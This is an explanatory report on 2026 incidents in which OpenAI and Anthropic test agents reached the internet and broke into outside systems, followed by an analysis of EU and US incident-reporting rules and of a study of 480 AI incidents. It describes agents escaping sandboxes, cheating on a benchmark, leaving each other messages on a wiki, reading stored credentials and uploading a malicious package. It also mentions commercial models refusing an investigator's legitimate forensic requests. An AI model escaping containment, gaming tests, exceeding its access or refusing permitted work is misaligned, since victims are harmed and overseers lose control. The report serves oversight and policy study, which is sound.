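An AI system can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were training or testing had got into other organisations' websites and computers. The AI Act's post-market monitoring would not have covered most of this activity, because the agents weren't part of a product on sale. The incidents still raise the same question as the cases of Claude, Grok and the sepsis model, because both the models and their surroundings contributed to them.

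### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Its agents took a test called ExploitGym in sandboxes, which were isolated virtual computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online, looked for the test's answers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

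A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data to a public page.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files or probing the machines they ran on. Some received rewards for it, which reinforced the habit. Agents meant to work separately also began leaving each other messages. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' improvised message board.

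The test setup was also at fault. The sandboxes relied on a service for downloading software, and flaws in that service let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also had software that checks a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. A safety test of ChatGPT could therefore have badly underestimated the danger in OpenAI's research environment, and a test without ChatGPT's safeguards could have exaggerated the danger to ChatGPT users.

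The benchmark score would not have exposed the cheating, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether an agent had the right answer, and most of the agents already had it by cheating. Some had read online that the published version also checks how an agent found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days, even though this could not raise their scores.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

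| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | Security staff rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed |
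| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face contained it and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it on 21 July |

OpenAI's announcement came ten days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and about eight weeks after its own staff first saw agents online. In it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This seems to refer to the alert of 19 July, which came three days after Hugging Face made the breach public.

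Hugging Face detected the intrusion without any access to the models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that a combination of alerts revealed the breach. At that point the company didn't know whose agents were responsible. To reconstruct what had happened, its staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used an open-weight model on their own machines.

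OpenAI estimates that the system it had deployed by late August to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is more sceptical, arguing that finding misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of them. OpenAI also made its estimate after it knew what to look for. The alert of 27 June is a further reason for doubt, because the test continued after it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

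Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, as DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology firms, pointed out soon after the breach. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research have since published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

### The German wiki

From May to early July, OpenAI agents also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, to exchange messages. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered this in late August. According to TechSpot, their dataset lists 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 agent names. The researchers believe the agents were doing timed tasks that required finding information online. The agents pooled answers, predicted upcoming questions and shared ways around their restrictions.

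The fault here was in the agents' environment, which was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. That restriction did not work on the wiki. A better restriction might have kept the agents off the wiki, but it would not have removed their tendency to look for a shared message board. The agents in the Hugging Face case created one on a different service.

A human moderator noticed the edits on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, according to the timeline Willison reproduced. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut them down.

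The researchers published their report on 4 September, nearly four months after the first edits. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day. Satter reported for Reuters that company officials had known about it for weeks.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concludes that none of the monitoring in place caught the activity, but the evidence doesn't establish that. If OpenAI stopped the agents in June because of what they were doing, its monitoring worked and its failure was not disclosing the activity. But the agents may have stopped only because the tests ended. OpenAI could settle this by publishing when and how it learned of the edits.

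The researchers could reconstruct the activity because a wiki keeps a public record of its edits. They would have found nothing if the agents had used a private message board. A separate article in The Next Web calls detection by outsiders with public data a "fragile arrangement". The same researchers soon reported apparent activity by OpenAI agents on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

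### Anthropic's connected tests

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Constantin describes one case as unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

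The misconfiguration was clearly a fault in the test environment, since the same actions would have harmed nobody in a properly isolated test. The OpenAI agents had to break through a barrier to get online, while Anthropic's already had a connection.

Anthropic nevertheless judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what their developer intended. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which don't include a separate case reported by UK government testers.

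The simplest way to catch the misconfiguration would have been to check whether the test machines could reach an outside address, which could be done without reading the models' output. A test of the model could have shown how Claude behaves when it has reason to suspect that a simulation is real. Anthropic needed both checks because the next fault in a test environment may be one that engineers have not thought to look for.

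### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but accounts differ on whether it also reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but doesn't specify which incident it concerned. The Next Web, citing Reuters, describes it as a report on the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident. Regnier may have been referring to the earlier Hugging Face report, in which case both outlets could have quoted the Commission accurately.

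Independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

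Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be taking a fairly narrow view of its duty to report serious incidents. The timing of a report also matters, but Regnier would not tell reporters when the Commission received the one that The Next Web describes.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

The main legal difficulty is Article 2(8), which exempts models still in testing. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, concludes that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face breach outside the Act's reporting rules. DIGITAL SME considers the breach reportable because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), also consider it reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

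The exemption applies more easily to the research model than to GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI never put the research model on the market. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version of Sol with fewer safeguards than the one it sells, but the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, treats different versions as the same model. The case for a duty to report is therefore fairly strong where a released model took part, but an almost identical breach by the research model alone might not have been reportable.

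The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how this limit applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they never chose to test on real systems, and the Commission could answer that the models acted on real systems anyway. MLex also reports that some people are asking whether the EU should change the law to cover the testing phase.

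The Act's list of harms that make an incident serious poses a separate problem. The Hugging Face breach at least matches the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches, but the wiki incident fits less well. The main loss may have been a moderator's time, and The Next Web notes that nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applies.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have done so. This definition includes near misses, so it would count more of these events. The AI Office could then have learned in June that OpenAI's agents were evading restrictions, if OpenAI knew by that time. The office would also receive many trivial reports and would need enough staff to find the important ones.

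Wei and Heim also describe a conflict between using incident reports to help other companies learn from mistakes and using them to enforce rules. Companies may stay silent if a report could lead to a fine. Few reporting systems in other industries try to serve both purposes. The AI Office receives incident reports and can also fine the companies that file them, which gives a company a reason to treat a borderline case as exempt.

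American state laws have similar gaps. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined laws in California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. One of these sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face breach may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all of them. They point out that officials would often need the information in a report to decide whether the law requires one.

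Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The NIST framework is voluntary, so it would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Congress anything.

### A study of 480 recorded incidents

Estimating how often companies detect their own AI failures requires more than a few prominent cases. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for a pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. From 1,365 records, they selected 1,123 incidents between 2020 and 2026 that were relevant to oversight after release. Removing malicious misuse and misinformation left 568, and then removing scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases left 480.

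Software searched the reports and data on each incident for evidence that an organisation had followed the AI Act, the NIST framework or the EU's data protection law. It assessed monitoring under Article 72 of the AI Act using keywords about monitoring and how the incident was detected. To assess whether a company had withdrawn a system, it searched for words such as "recall", "suspension" and "shutdown".

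The software found no evidence of post-market monitoring in about 370 of the 480 incidents (77.1%). Internal monitoring detected only 24. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases revealed the other 456. The study rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

The method produces much of that contrast. If the rating depends partly on how an incident was detected, incidents detected by internal monitoring will usually get a better rating. The comparison therefore can't show that monitoring makes a company more compliant in other ways. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the group of 24 is small, and that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in general.

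The 77.1% figure is also a poor estimate of how many companies had no monitoring, because a news report may not mention monitoring that took place. A journalist covering Claude's decline in August 2025 could have quoted frustrated users without mentioning Anthropic's evaluations, and a keyword search of the article would have found no sign of monitoring. The study also treats missing evidence inconsistently. For data protection, it classed 92.2% of the relevant incidents as having insufficient evidence, but for Article 72 it mostly counted missing evidence as non-compliance.

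The database also over-represents failures that outsiders discover. Suppose companies detect 500 of 1,000 faults and outsiders detect the other 500. If 5% of the faults detected by companies and 95% of those detected by outsiders become public, the database would contain 25 incidents detected by companies and 475 detected by outsiders. Internal monitoring would appear to have found 5% of the faults, the same share as in the study, when it had found half. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this bias but can't measure it, because nobody has a list of the faults that companies fixed without disclosing them.

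Article 72 did not bind most of the organisations in the study, because it began to apply only in August 2026. The rules on serious incidents started then too, yet the study reports that 82.9% of the relevant incidents showed no evidence of having been reported under those rules. The Act also exempts many systems because they are not high-risk or have no connection with the EU. "Non-compliant" in the study can therefore mean only that a report contained no sign of something the Act would now require from certain providers.

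The study's labels for the NIST framework don't match the framework itself.

| Part of the framework | The study's label | What the framework covers there |
|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1 | Ongoing monitoring | Setting priorities among risks and planning responses |
| MANAGE 2 | Risk response | Increasing benefits and limiting harm, including ways to switch a system off |
| MANAGE 3 | Communication and transparency | Risks and benefits from third parties |
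| MANAGE 4 | Decommissioning | Plans for monitoring, response, recovery and communication |
| GOVERN 4 | Accountability structures | A culture of considering and communicating risk |

Because of this mismatch, the study's counts could still be useful as a description of what the reports mention, but not as scores for the parts of the framework it assigns them to. The study found that 57.5% of incidents led to some form of recall, suspension or removal, and presents this as success under MANAGE 4. Switching off a system belongs mainly under MANAGE 2.4, although the monitoring plans in MANAGE 4.1 should also cover decommissioning. The study found continuous monitoring in 9.4% of incidents and assigned it to MANAGE 1, but the framework covers it in MANAGE 4.1 and MEASURE 2.4. The study doesn't score the MEASURE function.

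The error rate of these counts is unknown because Mumtaz and colleagues leave comparing their automated coding with experts' judgements to future research. A keyword search could mistake a company's promise to monitor a product for evidence that it was already doing so.

The finding that outsiders revealed 95% of the incidents is more reliable, as long as it is applied only to incidents that became public. It fits the Hugging Face breach, which the victim detected, and the wiki, which independent researchers exposed. Measuring how many faults companies detect on their own would require records of the faults they never announced.

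Wei and Heim explain that a volunteer database is unlikely to obtain those records because companies and governments have not committed to supplying information, and most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Other industries collect reports from more of the people who see things go wrong. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for workers including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the regulator's reporting systems. Researchers could make that estimate because they had several sources to compare, which the study of AI incidents lacked.
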